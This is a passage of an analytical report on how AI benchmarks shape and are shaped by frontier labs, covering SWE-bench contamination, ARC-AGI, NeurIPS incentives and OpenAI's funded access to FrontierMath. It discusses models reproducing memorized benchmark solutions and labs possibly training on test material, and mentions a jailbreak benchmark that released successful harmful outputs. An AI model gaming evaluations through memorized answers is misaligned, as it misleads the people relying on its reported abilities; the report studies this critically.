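where w is the task's value to society, x how easily effort improves it, s how much luck affects the score, and r how much the lab dislikes risk. If x, w and r are all 1, a score without luck deserves a weight of 1, and a score with s = 1 deserves only ½. A cautious lab wants compensation for the chance that its work will not show up in the result, so noisy tests are an expensive way to motivate it.

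Haupt and colleagues applied these ideas to a standard collection of older language tests, using small open models. For half of the test items, the cheapest way to raise performance was to train on example answers. For a third it was reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from graded attempts, and for only 14 percent it was more general training on text. They also used a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with, and the mathematics tests rated poorly by that standard. These results show how a lab that cared only about the score could raise it most cheaply. The researchers assumed that real labs care about the score and did not test this on any company's decisions.

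### SWE-bench

SWE-bench is the best-documented example of a university benchmark that frontier labs adopted. Its creators at Princeton and Chicago collected bugs that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model receives a user's description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and it has to change the code to fix the bug. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model cannot see. One set failed before the human fix and passed after it, and the other checks that the model's change broke nothing else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

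This design used real problems and made grading automatic, but the benchmark was narrower than its name suggests. More than half of the original 2,294 tasks came from two projects. Willison counts 850 from Django, which people use to build websites, and 386 from SymPy, which does algebra.

To make SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and removed those that were unfair or impossible. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers took part. OpenAI therefore spent a good deal of money improving a university group's test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says that scores on the improved version became a standard figure in announcements of frontier models. It adds that tracking coding skills is an important part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its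 policy for managing severe risks, which is evidence that OpenAI used the benchmark for more than advertising.

Scores rose quickly. The first figure below comes from the creators' 2023 paper and the others from the companies' announcements.

| Date | Model | Score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 1.96% | Original |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 33.2% | Verified |
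| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 49.0% | Verified |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 74.9% | Verified |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 80.9% | Verified |

Part of the first jump came from the change of test. When OpenAI introduced the Verified subset, it reported that GPT-4o's solve rate was about twice as high on the subset as on the original test.

The later scores are not strictly comparable either. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, because labs often left out tasks that did not run reliably on their computers. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 missing tasks, its score would have been about 71.5 percent. The scaffold, the software that lets a model open files and run commands, affects scores more. In a separate article on the difficulties of benchmarking, Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold alters GPT-5's result by up to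 11 percent and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15 percent. The best score rose by only six points between August 2025 and February 2026, so better scaffolds could account for some of that gain.

OpenAI's staff wondered whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. They had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that o3, one of the company's models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the tasks. In one, the hidden tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned, so a model could fix the problem correctly and still fail. In another, the original programmer had fixed three problems at once, and the tests checked all three although the description covered only one.

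Those flawed tasks number about 82, or 16.4 percent of the whole benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score 83.6 percent, barely above the best published result. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 percent. OpenAI examined only the tasks that o3 had trouble solving, so the true error rate may be higher than 16.4 percent.

Some models solved flawed tasks anyway, which made OpenAI suspect contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the release notes for a later version of Django. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized material, with up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced details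 of some human-written fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix when given only the task's ID.

Contamination on this scale makes the benchmark useless for measuring small improvements, but it is weak evidence of the labs' priorities. The repairs and the discussions about them are public, so a lab that collects code from the internet will pick them up whether or not it cares about SWE-bench. Commissioning thousands of new repair tasks is a deliberate choice, but a contamination check would not detect it.

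Contamination does not necessarily change which model looks best. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 4,605 benchmark scores to adjust the price of AI services for quality. Leaving out the benchmarks that others had flagged as contaminated hardly changed the ranking of models (the agreement was 0.998). But it moved the estimated annual change in price by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the annual fall Zhu reports (0.73 log points, or about 52 percent). So contaminated tests may do little harm to a customer who only wants to know which model is better, but they could badly mislead a manager who wants to know how much better the new model is.

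OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on 23 February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind in which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. OpenAI had a commercial reason to drop Verified, since Anthropic held the record on it. But its evidence is convincing, because it reported contamination in its own model as well as its competitors', and Epoch AI now also labels Verified "Flawed".

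The Princeton group kept some influence. In February 2026 it published results for the current models on its official leaderboard, all run with the same simple agent, and Willison welcomed them because the labs had not reported the scores themselves. But OpenAI had chosen which subset of the tasks became the standard, and it decided for itself when to stop using that subset. Its statement announcing the decision mentions the original SWE-bench but does not name the people who made it. The group's most lasting contribution may be the test's format, which SWE-bench Pro keeps. A model has to fix a real software fault, and hidden checks test the fix.

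### ARC-AGI

Unlike programming, solving ARC-AGI puzzles is valuable to labs only if somebody tests it. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the puzzles in 2019 to test how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns one grid into the other. The system must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Nobody sells a product that does this, so commercial demand cannot easily explain why a lab would work on these puzzles.

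Language models did badly on the ARC-AGI benchmark for years, and GPT-4o scored about 5 percent in 2024. That December ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, announced that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with far more computing. It also disclosed that OpenAI had trained the model on 75 percent of the benchmark's public puzzles. This was legitimate, because François Chollet, who created the benchmark, had published those puzzles for practice. It is also a well-documented case of a lab adding a benchmark's material to its training.

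Training on ARC-AGI's practice set probably took OpenAI little effort. The set holds only a few hundred puzzles, and the company was already building models that reason at length because they do better at mathematics and programming. ARC-AGI may have affected what OpenAI tested and announced much more than what it built. Practice may also have taught models less than the benchmark's purpose suggests. shash42 cites a later paper, *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, as showing that the first version did not really require reasoning. In 2025 ARC Prize released a second version, and the leading models at first scored in the low single digits on it, so the benchmark's creators could still set labs a new target after the first version had stopped being difficult.

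### Would labs have done it anyway?

Fast-rising scores on a benchmark don't by themselves show that it changed what labs work on. Labs may have wanted the skill all along, and the benchmark may only have recorded their progress. Writers often treat the influence of benchmarks as established, however. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well models predict which company founders will succeed, opens by asserting that SWE-bench and ARC-AGI show how shared datasets speed up progress. Quanta Magazine writes that benchmarks can "dominate the behavior of the entire field".

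This rival explanation is strong for programming. GitHub began offering Copilot, a programming assistant built on an OpenAI model, in 2021, two years before SWE-bench existed. Programmers pay for such tools, and labs employ many programmers, so better models also speed up the labs' own research. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it switched immediately to another programming test, as a company would if it wanted the skill and used the benchmark to measure it.

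Creators also follow the labs. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, says that anyone who finds a useful task that current models fail after half a day's effort has found a benchmark. By that standard, the labs' latest models determine which tasks are worth publishing. If a creator picks a skill that models have almost acquired, scores will soon rise even if every lab ignores the benchmark.

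Labs and benchmark creators might also both favour tasks that are easy to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, so technical change favours what people can measure. A program can check a bug fix or the answer to a competition problem in seconds, which helps a creator who needs cheap grading and a lab that needs millions of graded attempts for training. Both would then settle on programming and mathematics without either influencing the other.

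*Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* matched samples from tests of AI agents with the activities and skills that jobs require, and its results fit this explanation. The tests concentrated on software engineering, far out of proportion to its share of jobs and economic value. If market size alone determined which tests were created, office work should have attracted many more of them. The study covers what benchmark creators publish, not what labs work on, so it cannot show whether creators lead labs or follow them.

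To separate these explanations, researchers would need two skills that are about equally valuable to labs and equally easy to grade, only one of which receives a popular benchmark. They could then compare how the labs' efforts changed:

effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

Here A₁ and A₂ are the labs' spending on the benchmarked skill before and after the benchmark appeared, and B₁ and B₂ are their spending on the other skill at the same times. If spending on the benchmarked skill rose from $10 million to $30 million while spending on the other skill rose from $10 million to $25 million, the benchmark accounts for only $5 million of the $20 million increase. The other $15 million matches the increase in spending on the other skill, which reflects the labs' general expansion.

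Labs keep these budgets secret. Public scores are a poor substitute because training on the test task raises them, so a researcher would need fresh, private tests of both skills. The benchmark's publication date would also have to be more or less accidental, since a creator who expects labs to turn to a subject may publish just before they do. Koch and Peterson counted papers to show when research narrowed, and Baack and colleagues used counts to show what labs advertised, but neither study makes this kind of comparison.

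Even a good comparison of two existing skills would miss part of a benchmark's effect. In *Position*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues borrow the biological idea of exaptation, in which a trait that evolved for one purpose becomes important for another. They argue that when one rule of selection dominates a field, ideas that do not fit it have "nowhere to persist". If they are right, benchmarks may have their largest effect on projects that nobody started or that ended early, which leave few records.

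SWE-bench's creators may well have influenced which programming skills the labs worked on, though on present evidence they did not get the labs interested in programming. Earlier tests mostly required short, self-contained functions. In SWE-bench, models had to find and repair a fault in a large existing project, and the labs adopted it as their headline measure within about a year. Customers also wanted help with large projects, so the labs would probably have reached this kind of work eventually. A shared benchmark with automatic grading gave them a reason to do it sooner, and to favour faults that a hidden test can check over programming work that can't be graded this way.

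## What benchmark creators gain in citations, publications and careers

Academic benchmark creators seldom control what a lab does with their test. Some receive payments and early access to models, but otherwise they can hope for publications, citations and a good job, as other researchers do. These rewards matter to frontier labs indirectly, because they influence which tests are available to labs. Until a few years ago the rewards were meagre, even though other researchers depended on these datasets for their own papers.

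### A conference track for datasets

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the most prestigious places to publish machine learning research. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021) reported that in recent years the conference had accepted fewer than five papers a year that proposed new datasets, and about ten more that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. A state-of-the-art result on a popular dataset helped researchers get papers accepted, so benchmark creators were helping others publish while struggling to publish their own work.

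Vanschoren and Yeung partly blame reviewing rules that suited algorithms. NeurIPS reviewers normally don't know who wrote a paper, but dataset creators often can't hide their names because the site hosting the data may identify them. Datasets also need checks that algorithms don't, such as how people collected the data, whether it is biased and whether it will stay available. The new track had its own criteria and let reviewers see the authors' names.

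The NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks Track drew 484 submissions in its first year, according to *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021). Of the 174 accepted papers, roughly 55 percent introduced datasets, 20 percent benchmarks and 25 percent both, so about 78 introduced a benchmark. Later figures come from NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025), a NeurIPS fact sheet (2024), and a list of the 2023 papers that NeurIPS posted on the data-sharing site Hugging Face.

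| Year | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 174 | 36.0% |
| 2023 | 987 | 322 | 32.6% |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 460 | 25.3% |
| 2025 | 1,995 | – | – |

The NeurIPS fact sheet (2025) reports 5,290 accepted papers but does not divide them by track. Growth in submissions slowed to about 10 percent in 2025.

The acceptance rate fell partly because the organisers deliberately brought the track's standards closer to those of the main conference from 2024, when the main conference accepted 25.8 percent of its submissions. By then, a benchmark paper was about as hard to get into NeurIPS as any other paper and brought much the same credit. The track's papers have appeared in the main proceedings since 2022. They made up about a tenth of all accepted papers in 2024, and a paper from the track won one of the four best-paper awards in 2025.

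The papers are still hard to judge. The track's chairs explain that a dataset is rarely "technically incorrect" the way a proof or an algorithm can be, so reviewers' scores cluster at the high end. Reviewers also have no agreed way to weigh a test that fills a gap in a small field against one for a famous problem. In 2025 the chairs therefore asked senior reviewers to rank the papers they oversaw and to justify in detail any that scored below the track's average of 4.25.

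After the 2025 decisions, NeurIPS surveyed authors and reviewers. A quarter of the 851 authors who replied said that review quality needed to improve, and some of them complained that reviewers cared more about new methods than about real-world impact. Of the track's 2,680 reviewers, 155 replied, and 11% of those had judged the papers without looking at the datasets. Conscientious reviewers were probably more likely to reply, so the true share may well be higher.

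NeurIPS renamed the track "Evaluations & Datasets" for 2026 (NeurIPS, 2026). The new call for papers invites audits of existing benchmarks, critiques and negative results, and authors need not "beat a baseline". This gives researchers more reason to check other people's benchmarks instead of creating new ones.

### Do benchmark papers get more attention?

Acceptance at NeurIPS does not guarantee that anyone will use a benchmark. *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, by Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed comparison of benchmark papers with other papers. It covers three subjects in language-model safety: jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes) and hallucination (plausible but false output). Chu, Shen and colleagues found 31 benchmark papers released between November 2022 and November 2024, which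 they believe were all that qualified. They compared these with 382 other papers on the same subjects, taken from four curated reading lists on the code-sharing site GitHub.

GitHub users can give a project a star, which works as a bookmark and a mark of approval. Chu and colleagues compared the two groups on stars and citations with a statistic called Cliff's delta:

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

Here X is the number of stars of a randomly chosen benchmark and Y is that of a randomly chosen other paper. δ would be 1 if benchmarks always had more stars and 0 if neither group had an advantage. For stars, δ was 0.347, so ignoring ties, a benchmark would have more stars than another paper in about 67 of 100 random pairs. For citations per day since release, δ was 0.112, or about 56 pairs in 100, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

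| Measure | δ in favour of benchmarks | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars | 0.347 | 0.004 |
| GitHub stars per day | 0.301 | 0.012 |
| Citations | 0.130 | 0.237 |
| Citations per day | 0.112 | 0.309 |
| Scientific fields citing the paper | 0.052 | 0.632 |

On average, though, the other papers usually did better. Both results can be true because a few very successful papers can raise an average without affecting most pairs. Faster R-CNN, for example, a 2015 method for finding objects in pictures, has more than 56,700 citations and won a NeurIPS award in 2025.

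Chu and colleagues conclude that the citation differences are small, since samples of this size would have detected a δ of 0.33 about 88 percent of the time. But the 95 percent confidence interval for citations per day runs from −0.09 to 0.31, so benchmarks may still have a modest advantage. The control group also came from reading lists, which tend to include already prominent papers, so benchmarks would probably look better compared with ordinary papers.

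The result for stars also needs qualifying, because only papers with public code can have them. Of the 31 benchmarks, 27 had released their code, compared with 168 of the 382 other papers. People presumably star code they might want to run, and benchmarks are made to be run, so their stars may reflect that purpose more than researchers' admiration.

### Famous authors and working code

Chu and colleagues then looked for what the most cited of the 31 benchmarks had in common. They examined eleven factors outside the code, such as the number of authors, the rank of their universities and whether a company took part. Author prominence stood out, with a rank correlation of 0.71 with citations per day, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. They measured prominence by the highest h-index among a paper's authors. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that the researcher has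 h papers with at least h citations each.

Little of the correlation can come from popular benchmarks raising their authors' h-indexes, because one paper can raise a researcher's h-index by no more than one. Prominent researchers may attract attention whatever they publish, which the sociologist Robert Merton named the Matthew effect in 1968, or they may make better benchmarks. Chu and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations.

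Company involvement made no detectable difference to citations (p = 0.834). The effect of a paper's publication status narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.072), but with only 31 papers, this is weak evidence that formal publication doesn't matter. A well-known author may help a benchmark spread before any conference has accepted it.

Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run every benchmark's code, spending at most four hours on each. The work took more than 220 person-hours. Only 39 percent of the benchmarks ran as published, and another 29 percent ran after repairs. The usual problems were mismatched software versions and file paths that existed only on the authors' computers.

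Benchmarks with runnable code had more citations per day than those without any code (p = 0.004), but the groups were small. The published percentages imply about 21 benchmarks in the first group and seven in the second. Standard measures of how well the code was written and maintained did not correlate significantly with citations.

These findings rely on citations as a proxy for use, since nobody keeps a central record of who runs which benchmark. A paper may cite a benchmark only to criticise it or to list related work. The two proxies, stars per day and citations per day, correlate only moderately (0.47). Citations are an even poorer guide to use by frontier labs. The AIME, for example, is popular with developers but has no research paper to cite. The 31 benchmarks all test safety, so the results may not hold for capability benchmarks such as GPQA or SWE-bench, which labs advertise much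 more.

### What these rewards encourage

These incentives would encourage creators to make tests that current models fail, summarize the results in one number, choose memorable names, and move on to new projects instead of maintaining their tests. The evidence is stronger for some of these habits than for others.

There is fairly good reason to think that creators gain from making benchmarks difficult. When models already pass a test, labs have nothing to announce and researchers have little to improve. Some benchmarks, such as *Humanity's Last Exam*, were deliberately designed to produce low scores at launch. Conference reviewing probably also encourages novelty, since 84 percent of papers accepted to the NeurIPS datasets track in 2025 introduced new datasets. However, a datasets track will naturally accept many such papers, and without the same figure for rejected papers, nobody can tell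 how much reviewers preferred novelty.

A single number is convenient for a leaderboard but can hide a weakness. Suppose 90 of a test's 100 questions concern Western countries and 10 concern the rest of the world. A model that answers 95 percent of the Western questions correctly and 20 percent of the others scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20 = 87.5 percent. The same model would score 57.5 percent if the test gave both parts equal weight, so the total depends heavily on the weighting, which few readers will look up.

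Creators can also publish a number without settling what it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. According to the summary in *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), more than half used a contested definition of what they tested or gave none, and slightly less than half reported no argument or evidence that the test measured what it was named for.

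To test "mathematical ability" properly, a benchmark creator has to decide whether it means getting sums right in an engineering office or reasoning as people do, write down the definition, build questions that fit it and check that they do. This work doesn't obviously bring more citations. Bean and colleagues' results are what one would expect if reviewers and users seldom insist on these steps. Their review appeared in the NeurIPS track, so researchers can also get published there by documenting the neglect.

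*BetterBench*, a 2024 assessment by Anka Reuel and colleagues, set out 46 good practices covering a benchmark's life from design to retirement and checked 24 benchmarks against them. Most did not report whether differences between models were statistically significant, and most did not make their results easy to replicate, so their headline scores seem more reliable than they are.

There is hardly any evidence on whether a memorable name helps a benchmark attract users. Chu and colleagues did not include names among their eleven factors. *Humanity's Last Exam* has a name that journalists were bound to repeat, and *Nature* published the work under a much drier title, but one famous example is little help in judging whether the exam would have had fewer users with a dull name.

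The neglect of upkeep is better documented. A researcher who spends six months on a new benchmark and submits it to NeurIPS has about a one-in-four chance of getting it published, whereas until recently the same time spent repairing an old benchmark would rarely have produced a paper. Chu and colleagues also see a problem with incentives, since peer reviewers don't assess a project's code and citation counts don't reflect its quality. The people who lose time over bad code, they add, are often students with no power to change the system. They found no significant improvement between 2023 and 2024 in the share of benchmarks that ran.

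Most researchers in these fields maintain their code badly, but benchmark creators do somewhat better than the rest. They made more changes after release (δ = 0.389) and made them more often (δ = 0.309), and their code did slightly better on automated checks. The rewards have therefore not made benchmark creators unusually careless.

Benchmark creators' lapses do more harm than other people's because others build on their results. Of the 27 benchmarks with public repositories, 21 used OpenAI's Python library, which changed its commands in version 1.0, and six of those had not properly prepared for the change. When the two testers hit the resulting failures, one rewrote the commands according to OpenAI's guide and the other patched around them. Both got the code to run, but two papers that used such different repairs could report different scores for the same model on nominally the same benchmark.

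Chu and colleagues also examined JailbreakBench, a widely cited test of whether models resist jailbreaks. Its creators had published 1,803 model responses and marked 940 of them as successful jailbreaks. These included phishing instructions and defamatory articles, in plain text and without a warning, although the paper discusses ethics. Only 6 percent of the 31 benchmarks had ethical guidance alongside the code. Authors evidently put their effort into the paper, which is what reviewers read.

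NeurIPS has started to change some of these incentives. Since 2025 it has required authors to host datasets on lasting public sites and describe them in a standard machine-readable format. More than 80 percent of accepted papers used one of four well-known platforms, but very few authors filled in the optional part of the format, which covers how they collected the data and what biases it may have. Sixty-three percent of the surveyed authors thought the new requirements were effective at raising standards, though it isn't yet known whether the datasets will still work in five years.

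### From benchmarks to jobs

Several well-known benchmark creators have moved to organisations that build or test frontier models. Samuel Bowman, who helped create GLUE and GPQA at New York University, went to Anthropic. David Rein, GPQA's lead author, joined METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Jacob Steinhardt, the senior author on MMLU and MATH, co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems. Hendrycks, the lead author on both papers, runs the Center for AI Safety.

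Other benchmark creators started companies. François Chollet left Google in 2024 and co-founded both an AI start-up, Ndea, and the foundation that runs ARC-AGI. The Berkeley researchers behind Chatbot Arena turned it into a company in 2025.

These examples don't show that creating a benchmark helps a career, because they include only the creators of famous benchmarks and leave out the hundreds of people whose tests nobody adopted. Bowman and Steinhardt were already professors with substantial reputations, and labs were hiring machine learning researchers of every kind in those years. Showing a benefit would require following benchmark authors and similar researchers who published methods instead, and comparing where they worked a few years later.

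Still, the moves could affect which tests people write. A doctoral student who hopes to work at a frontier lab has a reason to choose subjects that interest the labs, and perhaps to avoid ones that would embarrass them. Creators might then anticipate the labs' priorities without being asked. That would be hard to detect from outside, because a student who sincerely shares the labs' interests would choose the same subjects.

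### Whose work, whose prestige?

Branford and Kraft think that benchmarking distributes its rewards unjustly. They rely on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who defined exploitation as a social process that regularly transfers the energies of one group to another and leaves the two unequal. Nobody has to intend this, since it usually results from people following reasonable rules that consistently benefit the same group.

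Applied to AI, the argument is that researchers who want recognition are under pressure to improve a small set of public scores. They publish their methods and incremental gains, so anyone can use them. But only a company with enough computing power, customers and marketing can combine hundreds of these gains into a product and take the top of the leaderboard. The many researchers who did the work get only a citation, while a few institutions get the prestige, the income and more influence over what the field measures next.

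Branford and Kraft call this an "avoidable" structural injustice, the philosopher Maeve McKeown's term for cases where powerful agents could change an unjust arrangement but don't. They do not call it deliberate. They assume most researchers sincerely want good tests, and assign more responsibility to rich industrial labs because these are more able to change things.

Some of the evidence supports the charge of exploitation. The many people who wrote questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* appear in the *Nature* byline only as a consortium. Chu and colleagues' finding about prominent authors suggests that credit for benchmarks goes disproportionately to people who already have plenty. But the finding does not show that this credit was taken from others, as the charge requires.

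The argument is weaker when Branford and Kraft extend it to benchmark creators. They say creators can control the purposes of other people's work by defining a test, especially if they can also influence whether others adopt it. Few can, since many benchmarks go almost unused. Branford and Kraft answer the objection that benchmarks are open to all by saying that only wealthy institutions can turn the gains into lasting advantage. This is a good answer for small labs that compete on benchmarks, but it leaves the typical creator among the people whose work others profit from. Branford and Kraft come close to saying so when they later describe researchers who design benchmarks as "powerless".

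They also cover little of what small groups gain from a shared test. A public score lets researchers without a great reputation prove a point, as the developers of the statistical speech model and of AlexNet did. Persuading sceptical colleagues by argument alone would surely have taken them longer.

Branford and Kraft would answer that such victories date from a time when research cost less, and they are right about training models. A university group can no longer expect to top a general leaderboard against companies that spend billions. Work on less widely spoken languages, one of their examples, gets little attention however good it is, because the popular benchmarks are mostly in English.

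Writing a test is still much cheaper than training a frontier model, and a single programmer, such as Paul Gauthier, can produce a popular test. A benchmark is therefore one of the few ways a small group can afford to seek influence over frontier labs, even if it is unlikely to be adopted. Branford and Kraft want communities to run evaluations themselves, so that the people who do the work also keep the gains. Such a community could decide what to test and publish the results under its own name, but it would still need labs or their customers to notice the scores.

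## Who pays for benchmarks and what the payers get

Paul Gauthier could produce a popular benchmark alone because he reused existing exercises. A test that the best models still fail usually costs far more. The host of an Epoch AI podcast says that hard benchmarks now cost millions of dollars and that even the good ones last only a year or two. Few university groups have that much money. Some of the funding comes from frontier labs, which need difficult tests and also want to do well on them.

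A lab that pays for a benchmark has a conflict of interest because it could gain by influencing the results. Misconduct requires more, such as training a model on the answers or misleading people about a score. Critics of benchmark funding often treat evidence of a conflict as evidence of misconduct.

### What a hard benchmark costs

Much of the money goes to subject experts. For GPQA, several experts reviewed each science question, and specialists in other fields tried to answer it, so the creators could tell that the chemistry questions were hard for physicists. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thinks this expensive process helps explain why the benchmark lasted about two years. *Humanity's Last Exam* offered a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, according to the paper by Phan and colleagues. Most of the other contributors received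 only a place on the author list.

Marking is expensive unless a program can do it. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the organisers of a recent test of AI-written mathematical proofs paid expert graders, who met at Harvard for two days.

Creators also want a human baseline, a measurement of how well or how quickly people do the same tasks. MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, requires a model to rebuild an existing program without access to its source code. Tom Adamczewski, who leads the work, guesses that an experienced programmer without AI would need several weeks for one of the tasks, but stresses that he has no data. The expense of collecting data explains why he has none. At the $250 an hour in Heiner's estimate, three 40-hour weeks would cost $30,000 for one person's attempt at one task.

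Someone also has to pay to run the models. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested five AI systems on 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. A full run could cost up to $20,400 for one system and $102,000 for all five. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent and the others scored zero. A foundation could afford this once, but the cost recurs with every new generation of models.

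Burnham suggests judging benchmarking budgets as a share of AI companies' revenue. The budgets are tiny by that standard, and AI companies can most easily pay for benchmarks.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath began as a pilot, which the investor Nat Friedman funded. Epoch AI, the nonprofit that created the benchmark, then approached several possible funders, and OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. More than 60 mathematicians worked on them, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The problems came in three tiers, from hard undergraduate and olympiad mathematics to questions a doctoral student might meet early in research. When Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, the leading models solved less than 2 percent of the problems.

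Epoch AI's announcement of FrontierMath in November 2024 did not mention OpenAI. The public learned that OpenAI had paid for the test only around the time OpenAI presented its o3 model in December and said it could solve more than 25 percent of the problems. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the contract required OpenAI's permission before Epoch could disclose the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the launch but did not receive it until afterward, ahead of the o3 announcement. It then announced the partnership and updated its paper, but explained who owned the problems and who could read them only in January 2025, after public criticism.

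OpenAI owned all 300 problems. It could read the statements and solutions for all but 50, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch was still finalising this held-out set when it published its explanation, so the set was not available as an independent check when OpenAI announced o3's score. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written agreement to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

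Branford and Kraft point out that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. A written promise would have been easier to enforce, though just as hard for outsiders to check. Even a lab that kept such a promise would have an advantage, because it could use the problems for hill-climbing whenever it liked, while its competitors had to wait for Epoch to test their finished models. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI did this.

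Many of the mathematicians did not know that an AI company was paying. By Epoch's own account, its contract did not prevent it from telling them. Epoch admitted that its communication with them should have been "more systematic and transparent", and promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part. Some people will write questions for an independent exam but not for a company's private collection, and the contributors who didn't know about the sponsor could not make that choice.

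None of this shows that OpenAI cheated on the test. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which solved about 10 percent of the problems. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, which reprints a TechCrunch article, attributes the difference at least partly to computing power, since the version that scored 25 percent used more of it. Customers had reason to be annoyed that the product was weaker than the version demonstrated, but a model that had memorised the solutions should have done well with less computing power too.

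Better evidence comes from comparing results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with results on problems whose solutions Epoch held back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives both for GPT-5.4 Pro. By then FrontierMath also had a harder Tier 4, and OpenAI had neither the statements nor the solutions of its held-out problems.

| Part of the benchmark | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where it did not |
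|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

The ten-point gap in Tiers 1–3 looks suspicious until one works out how much such gaps vary by chance. If the model's true success rate is 50 percent in both groups, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/237 + 1/53)) ≈ 0.076

or 7.6 percentage points. A gap of ten points is only about 1.3 standard errors, which chance produces fairly often. In Tier 4 the model did better on the problems that OpenAI had never received. Epoch reports that neither difference is statistically significant.

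By the same calculation, with only 53 held-out problems, the gap in Tiers 1–3 would have to reach about 15 points for a standard statistical test to detect it. The comparison is therefore good evidence against wholesale memorisation, but it could easily miss a boost of five points.

The sponsor's access also improved the benchmark. 量子位 reports that OpenAI found more errors in the problems than expected while testing its models. Epoch then ran its own audit, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems and mathematicians to check them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 revision corrected 135 problems and removed 12, so 42 percent of the benchmark had been faulty. Other labs could hardly have found these errors, because they were not allowed to read the problems.

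OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4. Professors and postdocs wrote most of its original 50 problems, typically by spending several weeks on a small piece of research and condensing it into a question with a checkable answer. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent, and Epoch suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

Epoch's Tier 4 problems lasted 14 months. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems left after the revision. It also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. OpenAI put the result, rounded to 98 percent, near the top of its announcement,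 *GPT-6 Astra*.

OpenAI thus got a prominent advertisement from a test it had paid for. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 90.2 percent on the revised Tier 4 without Anthropic having access to the unpublished problems, so privileged access can't explain most of the rise in scores. Given these results, Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", but they have a better case about the secrecy.

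Epoch changed the terms for its next mathematics benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, which it launched in July 2026. Nobody has solved these problems, so there are no solutions to leak. Each comes with a verifier, a program that checks proposed answers. Epoch alone owns the benchmark, and anyone may buy access to the verifiers, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. The proceeds help pay the mathematicians, who are the main cost. OpenAI was the only buyer at launch.

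This is a cleaner arrangement, because Epoch disclosed it from the start and rivals can buy the same thing. But the verifier is still valuable, because a lab that has it can grade any number of attempts and could in principle use those grades in training. Epoch also earns money from a company whose models it ranks.

### Chatbot Arena

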